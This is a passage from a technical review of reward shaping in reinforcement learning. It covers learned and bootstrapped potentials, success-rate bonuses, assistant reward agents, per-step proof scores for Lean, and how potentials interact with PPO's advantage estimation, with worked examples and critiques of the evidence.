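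A further update leaves the final table Q∞ unchanged. Write V∞(s) for its highest value in state s. Taking the maximum over actions on both sides of the update, and moving the last term to the left, gives

(1 + η)V∞(s) = max E[ R + γ(1 + η)V∞(s') ].

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with (1 + η)V∞ in place of the value function, so (1 + η)V∞ must equal V*. Putting that back into the update gives

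Q∞(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − (η/(1 + η)) V*(s).

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the same. In the two-exit task with η = 1, going to B from A is worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and exiting at once is worth 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the difference is still 4.

The potential converges to ηV∞, which is (η/(1 + η))V*. The theorem as printed gives its limit as V*/(1 + η), but that is the limit of the value estimate. With η = 0 there is no shaping, so the potential must be zero, whereas the printed formula gives V*.

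### Why would this speed up learning?

Part of the answer is that the shaping acts like a higher learning rate. Suppose an algorithm estimates only state values and moves each estimate by a fraction α of its temporal-difference error. With the potential ηV, the change in V(s) is

α[R + γηV(s') − ηV(s) + γV(s') − V(s)] = α(1 + η)[R/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s)].

The right-hand side is an ordinary update for the same task with all rewards divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. With η = 2, the agent learns from rewards one third the original size, at three times the learning rate.

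Action values have an additional term that pushes each estimate in proportion to the action's advantage. For positive η, the sign in Adamczyk and colleagues' derivation means this term makes advantages larger, although they describe it as regularisation of the squared advantage, and regularisation usually shrinks something. In the two-exit task with η = 1, the shaped values at A are 4.5 and 0.5, a difference of 4, whereas halving the rewards would give 4.5 and 2.5, a difference of 2. Larger differences relative to the values may help a neural network, since its errors are then less likely to change which action looks best.

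Neither effect adds information about the task. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that no fixed potential would produce the same sequence of updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values doesn't apply.

### The experiments

In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, the proof covers η up to 0.11. The number of rounds the values needed to settle kept falling as η rose past that limit, and was about 20% lower at roughly three times the limit. This experiment updated every state using a known model of the grid, so it measures planning speed and involves no exploration.

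In their main test, Adamczyk and colleagues added the shaping to DQN on 40 Atari games. They trained for 10 million steps with η set to 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10, using five random seeds for each setting and game. They then compared the best non-zero η in each game with unshaped DQN. The shaped version scored more than 10% higher in 21 games, and more than 100% higher in 5 of those. In 6 games, every non-zero η did worse than unshaped DQN.

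Choosing the best η after seeing the results makes these counts look better than they should. If shaping had no effect and the seven settings differed only by luck, the unshaped agent would come first in about one game in seven, or 5.7 games out of 40. Finding harm in only 6 games is therefore no evidence that the method is safe. With only five noisy runs per setting, the best of the six shaped averages can also easily beat the unshaped average by 10% by chance.

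The aggregate result is stronger evidence, because it compares each η across all the games. The median score rose from about 45% of human performance to 60%, with the best results near η = 2, and several other values also gave lasting gains. However, every run used the same learning rate, and η = 2 may work partly by acting like a tripled learning rate. Running DQN with a tripled learning rate and no shaping would test this. Bahrpeyma recommends another comparison for methods of this kind, freezing the potential partway through training, which would show whether the continual updating matters.

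Evidence from continuous control is thinner. Adamczyk and colleagues added the shaping to TD3, which has separate policy and critic networks, replacing the maximum over actions with the critic's value for the action the policy chose. On Pendulum, a small task of swinging up and balancing a rod, the shaped agents did better over 20 runs for a wide range of positive η. On Hopper, the best η gave a slight gain that may be noise, and on a simulated humanoid they found no significant improvement.

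### Why does it work outside the range of the proof?

The Atari experiments used γ = 0.99, for which the proof holds for positive η only up to 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. The best value was about 400 times that limit, and even the smallest positive value tested was about 100 times the limit. Positive shaping within the proven range would have little effect, because the potential would never exceed about 0.5% of V*. The proof also holds for negative values down to −1, but these did worse in the experiments than η = 10.

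η is restricted because the proof assumes that each round completely replaces the old estimates. State B in the two-exit task, where the only move earns 10, shows what can go wrong. With η = 2, the target for V(B) is 10 − 2V(B), and the correct final value is 10/3 (about 3.3). The table starts from an estimate of zero.

| Round | Replace the estimate with the target | Move a tenth of the way to the target |
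|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | −10 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.19 |
| 4 | −50 | 2.53 |

With η = 2, completely replacing the old estimate amounts to a learning rate of 3, so each update overshoots by more than the last, while small steps approach the right answer. For a table of values and a fixed policy, any positive η is safe if the learning rate is low enough. Deep learners also take small steps, which probably explains why η = 2 didn't ruin training. The tabular result doesn't prove this, because a network's estimates also affect each other and the policy keeps changing.

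### Early errors and the choice of network

The feedback loop between the agent's value estimates and its shaping reward can magnify early mistakes. When the agent compares two actions in state s, the −ηV(s) term of the shaping reward is the same for both, so the comparison depends on the task rewards and on γ(1 + η) times the estimated values of the next states. With η = 2, errors in those estimates count three times as much as they would without shaping, even at the start of training, when the estimates are still arbitrary.

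For example, suppose two next states are equally good, but an untrained network values them at 0.5 and −0.5. At γ = 0.99, the action leading to the first looks better by 0.99 without shaping and by 2.97 with it. If the network overrates a state, the agent goes there and soon gathers the data to correct the mistake, but the agent tends to avoid a state the network underrates, so that mistake can last. In the Atari runs, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 2% over the first million steps, so from then on the agent would rarely reach an underrated state by chance. The convergence proof can't rule this out because it assumes every state keeps being updated.

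These errors can cause premature convergence just as designer bias can, though no designer introduced them. Bahrpeyma notes that existing analyses of the tabular case don't establish what happens when the loop also involves a neural network and replayed data. Bahrpeyma also warns that a learned potential won't be zero at terminal states unless the program sets it to zero.

Sources disagree about which of DQN's two networks should supply the potential in this loop. The online network changes with every update, while the target network is an older copy that the program refreshes at intervals, every 1,000 steps in these experiments. Using the slower copy normally steadies learning. Bahrpeyma therefore suggests computing the potential from the target network and updating it less often than the critic, but calls these design suggestions, not established solutions. Adamczyk and colleagues tried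 both networks and found that using the online one was crucial to getting any benefit, which surprised them because they too had expected the target network to be more stable.

The example of state B suggests a reason. If the potential comes from the target network, the program computes the target 10 − 2V(B) from an old copy of V(B), so the target stays fixed until the next refresh. A network that fully learns each target before the next refresh will go through the values 10, −10, 30 and −50, as in the middle column of the table. With the online network, the subtracted term grows along with the estimate, and V(B) settles at 3.3. A real network won't fit its targets completely between refreshes, so the swings should be smaller. Still, making the potential change more slowly may be the wrong safeguard when η is large.

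### Potentials from good and bad episodes

An agent can also build a potential from its record of which episodes went well. This depends less directly on the critic, so an error in the critic doesn't go straight into the shaping reward. Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, use a method called the adaptive potential function (APF). It ranks stored episodes by total reward and calls the top half good and the rest bad. After each new episode, it samples equal numbers of both and counts how often each state appears. The potential is a small network trained to predict

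(N_good − N_bad)/(N_good + N_bad),

which lies between −1 and 1. A state that appears 30 times in good episodes and 10 times in bad ones scores 0.5.

The task was to move the right arm of Baxter, a two-armed robot, to a target by turning three joints. Exact positions almost never repeat, so the method rounds the position of the arm's tip to the nearest 10 centimetres or so before counting. The learner, DDPG (a predecessor of TD3), still received the exact positions and joint angles. The task reward wasn't sparse, since its penalties already depended on the distance to the target.

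Over 20 training runs in simulation, DDPG alone failed 6 times and DDPG with APF failed twice. This is encouraging, but by Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Chen and colleagues report a far smaller p-value for the learning curves, 5.8 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Such a small value suggests that their test treated each of the 2,000 episodes as a separate sample, although they all come from the same 20 runs. With a trained policy, a real Baxter robot also reached the target in five steps.

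APF uses a difference of potentials, so it can draw on the theorem for changing potentials, with some reservations:

- The potential changes only between episodes, so the shaping rewards within each episode telescope properly. But the replay buffer holds 10,000 transitions and an episode has at most 100 steps, so a full buffer mixes at least 100 versions of the potential.
- The printed shaping formula leaves out γ, which was 0.99. The resulting error is at most 0.01 per step, against task penalties of at least 0.5.

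The more serious risk is to exploration. An episode counts as "good" only by comparison with the agent's other episodes, so if they all ended in the same dead end, APF would favour the parts of it that the better ones visited. Chen and colleagues warn that using the potential too early might trap the agent in a local optimum. Random exploration was enough to avoid this in their task, but they don't expect it to be enough in every task.

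In *APF+*, Chen and Schomaker (2025) extend the method to Atari games, where the state is an image and counting states is impractical. They first train a network for each game that compresses a frame into 260 numbers. One half of the network learns to reproduce the usual appearance of the screen, and the other half learns whatever the first half missed, such as a moving ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. Here the good episodes are the top 20%. Adding the potential to dueling DQN, a variant that estimates state values and advantages separately, improved results in 14 of 20 games.

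The compression matters because the potential can't distinguish states that look the same once compressed. The new network did better than an existing image encoder in 13 of the 20 games, and about as well as reading object positions directly from the game's memory. Chen and Schomaker rely on the same theorem for potentials that change over time.

### The same statistic as a bonus

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and colleagues, 2024) introduces SASR, which uses nearly the same information as APF but without the guarantee. For each state, SASR estimates the success rate, which is the share of the state's appearances that were in successful episodes. APF's score is 2p − 1, where p is the same share computed with "good" episodes instead of successful ones. Unlike APF, SASR gives the agent the success rate itself as a reward, rescaled and multiplied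 by a weight λ, whenever the agent is in the state.

SASR also accounts for uncertainty by drawing each state's success rate at random from a Beta distribution with parameters N_S + 1 and N_F + 1, where N_S and N_F count the state's appearances in successes and failures. A state the agent has never seen gets a random number between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. After 1 success and 9 failures, the average is 0.17 and the typical spread is 0.10. After 100 successes and 900 failures, the average is 0.10 and the spread is 0.01. Most episodes fail early in training, so familiar states soon get smaller bonuses than new ones, which encourages the agent to explore. Later the bonus settles near the true success rate. For continuous states, SASR estimates the counts from how many stored states lie nearby, using a fast approximation.

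Ma and colleagues report that SASR learns faster and more stably than several other methods on tasks with extremely sparse rewards. But a bonus for being in a promising state also rewards the agent for staying there. With γ = 0.99, an unscaled bonus is worth up to 90λ to an agent that waits forever in a state with a success rate of 0.9. If the success rate were used as a potential instead, the agent would gain nothing extra by waiting. SASR partly guards against this problem, because an episode spent waiting ends in failure and lowers the state's success rate. Bahrpeyma still places SASR among the methods with no guarantee, which seems right because nothing ensures that the rate falls fast enough.

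### A second agent that sets the reward

ReLara goes further by having a second agent learn the shaping reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024) train a policy agent on the task reward plus β times a reward suggested by a reward agent, which sees the state and the policy agent's action. The reward agent trains on the task reward alone, so it should learn to suggest rewards that lead the policy agent to succeed. This is similar to the learned weights of Hu and colleagues, but ReLara has no designer's shaping reward to adjust.

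The experiments used ten continuous-control tasks that gave a reward of 1 for meeting the goal and 0 otherwise. The table compares average returns over all of training on six of them. The baselines were standard algorithms, an exploration bonus and two other methods that learn a shaping reward.

| Task | ReLara | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot crawls past a set distance | 67.8 | 9.6 |
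| Robot arm pushes a cube to a target | 58.7 | 0.6 |
| Humanoid stands up from lying down | 29.7 | 9.3 |
| Two-legged robot stays upright | 77.1 | 71.0 |
| Robot arm reaches a point | 103.6 | 110.4 |
| Car reaches a hilltop flag | 0.89 | 0.94 |

ReLara clearly outperformed the baselines on six of the ten tasks and came close to the best baseline on the other four. These gains are larger than any that the potential-based methods above have shown in continuous control, although no experiment compares ReLara with those methods directly.

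The reward agent receives the same sparse reward as the policy agent, so at first it has nothing to learn from and its suggestions are random. Ma and colleagues argue that this randomness is useful because it pushes the policy in many directions until something succeeds. They also say the learned policy stays consistent with the original task because the reward agent has no other objective. That argument relies on what the reward agent is trained to do, so it holds only as far as the training has succeeded. The suggested reward is not a difference of potentials, so errors in it can accumulate. With β = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a mistaken suggestion of 1 on every step adds 20 to the discounted return, as much as 20 immediate task rewards. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the two agents converge, and Bahrpeyma found no invariance theorem for the method.

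One way to restore the true objective would be to switch the reward agent off partway through training, but learning became less steady when Ma and colleagues removed it for the second half. They also expect the reward agent to be unnecessary or even harmful where the task reward is already informative.

### The chance of finishing a proof

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) train language models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks them. A proof is a sequence of steps called tactics, and the task reward is 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. The ideal potential of a partial proof is its value, which here is the probability that the model will complete the proof.

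Suppose three steps remain and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. The value starts at 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and rises to 0.64, 0.8 and 1 as the steps succeed. Kim and Yun assume the model can't repair a proof after its first error, so a mistake at any point drops the value to zero. With this value as the potential and γ = 1, the shaping reward would be 0.13 if the model gets the first step right and −0.51 if it gets it wrong.

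Kim and Yun don't estimate this probability. They use Lean's error messages to give each step a score that roughly follows the same pattern:

- 1 for every step of a complete proof.
- −0.05 for a step before the first error in a failed proof.
- −0.1 for the step with the first error and every step after it.

The training method subtracts the model's average success rate on the problem from each score and adds the result to the usual signal for the whole proof.

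They point out that, for any single attempt, working backwards from the end gives potentials whose differences equal these scores. But the potentials differ between attempts, so the scores aren't potential-based shaping in the sense of the 1999 theorem. A successful five-step proof has a total score of 5, so its starting point must have a potential of −5. A five-step attempt that fails at the third step has a total of −0.4, which requires a starting potential of 0.4. Both attempts start from the same theorem, and policy invariance requires a single potential for that state. Kim and Yun acknowledge this limit, and use the theory to explain their design without claiming that it preserves the optimal policy.

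The gains were modest. The table gives the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F and ProofNet are standard collections of formal mathematics problems.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| With scores for each step | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| With scores added up over later steps | 57.5% | 18.6% |

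In the last row's version, each step also gets credit for the scores that follow it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This version was less stable, which Kim and Yun attribute to the lack of a value function to reduce random variation in the summed scores.

In a failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model took an equation that holds for all whole numbers and wrote out nine special cases of it, each a valid step. It then called an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic, which couldn't handle the problem. Only this final call received the larger penalty. The nine cases scored the same as useful steps would have, because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps finish the proof. A good estimate of the chance of finishing would have stayed low throughout, but the model would have to learn that estimate from its own attempts,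 with the same risk of early errors as in Atari.

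## What do advantage-based signals add in continuous control?

Many standard algorithms for continuous control already train the policy on estimates of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding an advantage-based shaping reward to one of them mostly repeats information the policy already receives. With an exact critic and unlimited data, the extra reward would not help and could hurt. Any gain must come from errors in the critic, from limited and noisy data, or from a potential that changes during training.

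### How PPO uses advantages

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates the advantage of each action in it. It then adjusts the policy network in several passes over the same batch. For each action, let ρ be the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let Â be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

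min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) Â),

where "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If Â is 2, the expression rises with ρ until it reaches 2.4 at ρ = 1.2, then stays flat. PPO therefore makes the action more likely, but has no incentive to raise its probability by more than about 20% per batch. If Â is −2, PPO has no incentive to lower the probability by more than about 20%.

The result depends heavily on Â. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed what is now the usual way to calculate it. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s') − V(s). If V is the policy's true value function, the average of δ over possible next states is exactly the advantage of the action. If V is wrong, δ is biased. GAE therefore adds later errors with shrinking weights:

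Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate equals δ. At λ = 1 the critic's later values cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(sₜ).

In the two-exit task, suppose the policy picks each move from A half the time. The true value of A is then (5 + 9)/2 = 7, and the true advantages are −2 for exiting and 2 for going to B. Suppose also that the critic estimates V(A) correctly but estimates V(B) as 5 instead of 10.

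| λ | Estimated advantage of exiting | Estimated advantage of going to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −0.25 |
| 0.95 | −2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |

At λ = 0, the critic's mistake makes the wrong exit look better. Larger values of λ correct this by using the reward of 10 that the agent actually received after B, but they also add noise from the random effects of everything that happened later. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than noise. More data can average out noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy however much data there is. They used GAE to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run by controlling joint torques directly.

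### GAE is already a form of reward shaping

If the potential is the critic's own estimate, Φ = V, the shaped reward is

r + γV(s') − V(s) = δ.

Schulman and colleagues point out that GAE is a discounted sum of shaped rewards, with γλ in place of the usual discount γ. The steeper discount matters because with γ alone, the potentials would telescope, leaving the task return minus V(sₜ).

When V is exact, the steeper discount leaves the expected advantage estimate unchanged. The policy's average advantage is zero from any later state, so each later δ averages zero whatever the agent did at time t. The first term therefore contains the action's whole expected effect. The same shortening of the reward horizon made Φ = V* attractive earlier, but here V is the current policy's value function and improves with the policy.

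A PPO agent already uses its own value estimate as a potential when it calculates advantages, without changing the reward. Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, which uses that estimate to shape the reward, was tested on DQN and TD3, which don't use generalized advantage estimation (GAE).

### Why a fixed potential cancels

Now suppose a designer adds ordinary potential-based shaping to PPO. Shaping lowers every state's value by Φ(s), so an accurate critic learns V − Φ instead of V. The temporal-difference error in the shaped task is

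r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s).

The Φ terms all cancel. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) note in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that GAE is then unchanged too, because it is a sum of these TD errors. PPO therefore makes the same policy update from the same data, with or without shaping.

The cancellation also applies to bad potentials. With Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = −20, going to B earns −20. The adjusted critic has values of 7 − 2 = 5 for A and 10 + 20 = 30 for B, so the error for going to B is −20 + 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 2, which is the true advantage.

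In a policy-gradient method without a critic, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return after every action in s, which leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates more or less noisy. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives this for undiscounted tasks, with a value function as the potential. A good potential provides a baseline for judging each return, which is one of a critic's functions.

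In PPO, shaping can still matter before the critic has adjusted. Suppose the critic's outputs are all zero at first and consider only the shaping rewards. Their contribution to GAE is

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + (γλ)²Φ(sₜ₊₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every action in sₜ, so only the later potentials can affect how actions compare. In a long episode, their weights add up to γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99, this total is 0.99 at λ = 0, about 0.83 at the common setting of λ = 0.95, and zero at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, about half of this weight falls on the next 11 states. Setting λ = 1 therefore removes the potential's guidance, except for its effect on noise.

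Errors in the critic enter the advantage estimate through the same formula, with the error at each state in place of Φ. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound with the same sum of weights, so the critic's bias disappears from the bound at λ = 1. The proof requires a critic that can represent the true values, and several other conditions that ordinary neural networks may not meet. The settings of λ that let a potential help PPO most therefore also leave it most exposed to critic errors.

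### Shaping can still change what PPO learns

Exact cancellation also requires a potential of zero at terminal states, correct handling of time limits and an unnormalised reward. Many implementations rescale rewards during training, which makes the cancellation only approximate.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much shaping still adds. They trained PPO with λ = 0.95 on small grid mazes where the agent saw only nearby cells. These tasks are discrete, so the results may not carry over to robots, although many robotics projects also use PPO. They compared two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles, with ten runs per condition.

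In a maze with a strip of lava and one gap, the shortest-path potential raised PPO's final success rate from 76% to 93%. Training with a straight-line distance potential ended at 61%, although the learning curve did not differ reliably from that of unshaped PPO. With the straight-line potential, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

The deaths, like the failures in Müller and Kudenko's Cart Pole test, happen because a negative potential gives the agent an immediate reward for ending the episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. An accurate critic would cancel this difference, but the critic isn't accurate early in training.

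The cancellation also assumes that the critic can learn V − Φ. In these mazes, Φ depended on the agent's position on the whole map, which the critic couldn't see. With the smaller of two fields of view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned an easy maze that all 10 unshaped runs learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest this limit on the critic as one possible cause but didn't test it. They tested whether the agents were looping because a negative potential rewards standing still. When they shifted the potential upwards to reverse that incentive, 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

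Cancellation may also partly explain why potentials helped the humanoid robot in Jeon and colleagues' experiment learn only slightly faster.

### Adding the temporal-difference error to the reward

A designer who wants to reward good actions directly might add c times the temporal-difference error to the task reward, where c is a positive constant. If V stays fixed, this is safe:

r + c[r + γV(s') − V(s)] = (1 + c)r + γcV(s') − cV(s).

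The right-hand side is the task reward multiplied by 1 + c, plus potential-based shaping with the potential cV. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and under the usual conditions neither does the shaping, even if V is completely wrong. With c = 1 and the mistaken critic from the table, exiting from A earns 5 − 2 = 3. Going to B earns −2.5, and leaving B earns 10 + 5 = 15, for a total of −2.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 11. Going to B therefore leads by 8, twice the original lead of 4.

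It is less clear what PPO would gain. Let W be the critic that PPO is training on the new reward, while V is the fixed one. The new temporal-difference error is

(1 + c)[r + γU(s') − U(s)], where U = (cV + W)/(1 + c).

So PPO acts as if its critic were U, a weighted average of V and W. This might help if V came from a better source than the agent's own training, or if averaging with an older critic made the estimates steadier. Once W has fully adjusted to the new reward, U is the true value function whatever V was, and every advantage is 1 + c times its usual size. Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes that factor too.

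If V is PPO's own current critic, U, V and W are the same from the start. The policy update stays the same after rescaling, and only the critic's training changes. The critic's errors are 1 + c times as large, so it can overshoot, as in Bootstrapped Reward Shaping. A fair test of such a method would compare it with PPO with the task reward multiplied by 1 + c, and with PPO with a faster-learning critic.

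Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reach a similar conclusion for language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. They show that rewarding each step with the model's own advantage produces the same policy-gradient update, except for its size, as rewarding only the final answer. They therefore use the advantage of a different policy, which they call the prover. The prover can be the same model making K attempts and keeping the best. If the model succeeds from a given point with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 4, a step that raises p from 0.2 to 0.3 earns about 0.17, while a step from 0.8 to 0.9 earns only 0.0015. The reward thus emphasises progress on problems the model usually fails.

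With provers of this kind, Setlur and colleagues report 5 to 6 times better sample efficiency and more than 6% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone. Very strong provers don't work well, because they can solve the problem from almost anywhere and so give every step a score near zero. The method has a weaker guarantee than potential-based shaping, because its update credits each step only with its own progress, so the prover's later scores don't cancel the earlier ones.

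### Two ways to misuse the advantage

The guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies holds when the reward is the one-step TD error. A designer might instead use GAE as the reward because it is usually a better estimate of the advantage. But GAE already includes later errors, so using it as the reward at every step counts those errors repeatedly. At λ = 0.95, an error at the start of an episode counts once, while one far into the episode counts almost 20 times.

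This can change the best policy. Suppose exiting immediately from A is worth 9.5, which is 0.5 more than going through B, and the critic's values are all zero. Adding the one-step error with c = 1 doubles the two totals to 19 and 18, so exiting is still best. With GAE at λ = 0.95 as the bonus, exiting is still worth 19. But going to B earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 on the first step, then reward and bonus totaling 20 on the second. That route is now worth 8.55 + 0.9 × 20 = 26.55, so the agent takes it even though it is worse under the original reward.

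**Using the advantage as a potential.** Potentials can depend on actions, and the advantage looks like a natural candidate because it is highest for the best action. With such a potential, shaping lowers each action value by Φ(s, a). If Φ is the full advantage, the shaped value is

Q(s, a) − A(s, a) = V(s),

which is the same for every action. In the original two-exit task, the optimal advantages are −4 for exiting and 0 for going to B. The shaped values are 5 + 4 = 9 and 9 − 0 = 9, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

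With Φ = cA, the shaped value is V(s) + (1 − c)A(s, a), so the gap between two actions' values is multiplied by 1 − c. At c = 0.5, the correct action leads by 2 instead of 4. At c = 1.5, the order reverses and the wrong exit leads by 2.

The learner can recover the correct choice by adding the potential back, as with any action-dependent potential. But if the potential is the exact advantage, the shaped values contain no information about which action is better, and all of it comes from the potential. With an estimated advantage, the shaped values do contribute, because they contain the estimate's error. PPO would need a correction in its policy update, similar to the one Xiao and colleagues built into their actor-critic algorithm.

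### Advantage value difference

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous reinforcement learning via advantage value difference reward shaping*, argue that shaping designed by experts or from heuristic rules can introduce cognitive biases and lead to suboptimal solutions. Their alternative, advantage value difference (AVD), takes its signal from the learner. According to the abstract, it uses the temporal-difference error to estimate the potential of states and the advantage function to guide learning towards more effective strategies. AVD is intended to improve exploration, speed up learning and guard against premature convergence.

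Lin and colleagues tested AVD with PPO in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They report that episode rewards were on average 23.5% higher than those of "state-of-the-art approaches" on the Hopper, Swimmer (a jointed robot in a fluid) and Humanoid tasks.

The abstract calls AVD "generalized potential-based" but doesn't give its formula, and that label alone doesn't settle whether the method preserves the optimal policy. Several different rewards would fit the description:

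- A positive multiple of the one-step error, with the critic held fixed, would be safe.
- An advantage-based potential would need adding back.
- If the potential of a state were its average temporal-difference error, it would be zero wherever the critic was accurate. The signal would then mostly reflect how wrong the critic was in each state. That might encourage exploration, but it wouldn't measure how promising a state is.

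The reported gain is also hard to interpret. The abstract omits the names of the competing methods, the number of training runs, the spread between runs and the results for each task. An average gain of 23.5% could come from three similar gains or from gains of 60%, 5% and 5.5%. By comparison, *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) includes diagnostics on ten MuJoCo environments with ten random seeds. Lin and colleagues give sparse rewards as their motivation, but the usual versions of these three tasks reward the robot for forward speed at every step.

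Even a reliable 23.5% improvement wouldn't show that AVD removes cognitive bias. Testing that would require comparing what agents learn from AVD with what they learn from a designer's shaping reward that contains a known mistake. The abstract doesn't mention such a test.

### PPO with the exact optimal value as its potential

On most robot tasks nobody knows V*, so researchers can't tell whether a disappointing result comes from a poor potential or from something else. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) avoided this problem by using a trading game with a known mathematical solution.

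In the game, a broker takes orders from clients, some of which arrive at random, and decides how fast to buy or sell in the open market. Trading quickly is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker holding stock whose price may move. The broker chooses an action 5,000 times per episode, each time a number between −100 and 100. The optimal policy earns an average of 0.13, whereas PPO without shaping earned −7.06 in the main comparison, even though it could observe everything relevant.

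Wong and Campajola then used the exact optimal value function as the potential. The average shaped reward for each step becomes

−k × (chosen action − best action)²,

where k is a positive number that can vary with time. As in the two-exit task with Φ = V*, the best action now has the highest average immediate reward. (The formula ignores the limits of ±100, which rarely mattered.)

They trained five pairs of agents, one with shaping and one without, using the same initial weights and market data within each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. The shaped agent did better in three of the five pairs. The typical distance from the best action fell by 1.76, but this interval also included zero.

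Five pairs are too few to show that shaping had no effect. The interval runs from serious harm to a gain larger than PPO's whole shortfall of about 7.2. But a perfect potential clearly didn't make the task easy, even though the theory might suggest it would.

Noise is one likely reason, because the potential changes whenever random orders or price signals arrive, and the shaping reward includes those changes as well as the effect of the action. The average shaping reward is informative, but shaping raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. Both groups also used λ = 0.99 with no discounting. With these settings, GAE spreads its weight over roughly the next 100 steps, which mixes the signal about one action with the effects of many later actions and random events. A smaller λ might have made better use of the potential, particularly before the critic adapted.

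The experiment also directly tested the signal that an advantage-based reward would use. Wong and Campajola took 120 states and compared two actions in each, one 10 units above the unshaped agent's choice and one 10 units below. They estimated which action was better by simulating the rest of the episode 32 times for each. They also ranked the actions by the immediate reward plus the critic's value for the next state, which gives the same ranking as the average temporal-difference error. The two rankings agreed in 51.7% of the states, and in 49.3% of the 71 where the simulations gave a clear answer. A reward based on this critic's temporal-difference error would therefore have been no better than chance at ranking nearby actions.

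Yet the critic did well by the usual measure, explaining about 93% of the variation in returns between states. Both results can hold because an action lasts only one five-thousandth of an episode. Changing the trading speed by 20 units changes the broker's stock by just 0.004, so the two next states are almost identical. The critic can estimate accurately which states are good and still miss the tiny difference between these two. Robots controlled many times per second present a similar difficulty, since one torque command barely changes the robot's position.

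The study also shows that a reward change can preserve the optimal policy and still hurt performance. Multiplying the reward by 100, for example, lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29 on average, and the critic's explained variance fell from 93% to 42%. Adding c times the temporal-difference error to the reward also rescales it, though normally by much less.

### Do learned signals remove bias?

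Learned signals remove one source of designer bias, the guess about which states or actions are promising, but introduce the critic's errors in its place. These errors vary between runs and feed back into learning, as in Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, whereas a designer's mistaken potential is the same in every run and can be spotted by reading the formula. Su and colleagues describe PPO as a closed loop in which critic errors bias the policy update and each change in the policy changes the values the critic has to learn.

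These errors are hard to measure unless the task has a known solution. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging* roughly checks the estimated advantages in MuJoCo against 1,000-step simulations from 16 states per seed. In language models, *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compares PPO's critic with values estimated from repeated sampling. The critic's error generally grew as the text got longer, and by the end its mean squared error was about 0.15, three times that of a critic with access to privileged information. A signal from PPO's critic would contain no human heuristics, but it would still often be wrong.

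Designers also keep a good deal of influence, because they choose λ, the weight on the signal, what the critic can observe, and the task reward it learns from. If a driving reward favours reckless trips over staying parked, an accurate critic will give reckless actions a positive advantage.

Fading the guidance out, as PIES does, is possible in PPO too. *MIRA* (2026) describes a method that leaves the reward alone and adds a guidance term, partly from a language model, to PPO's advantage:

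Ã = ηA + ξU,

where U is the guidance and η and ξ are weights. As ξ shrinks to zero, the update approaches that of ordinary PPO. The accompanying theorem says that any policy at which PPO would stop changing is also a stopping point for this method in the long run. Such points include poor policies as well as optimal ones, so bad guidance can still leave the agent at one of them before it fades.
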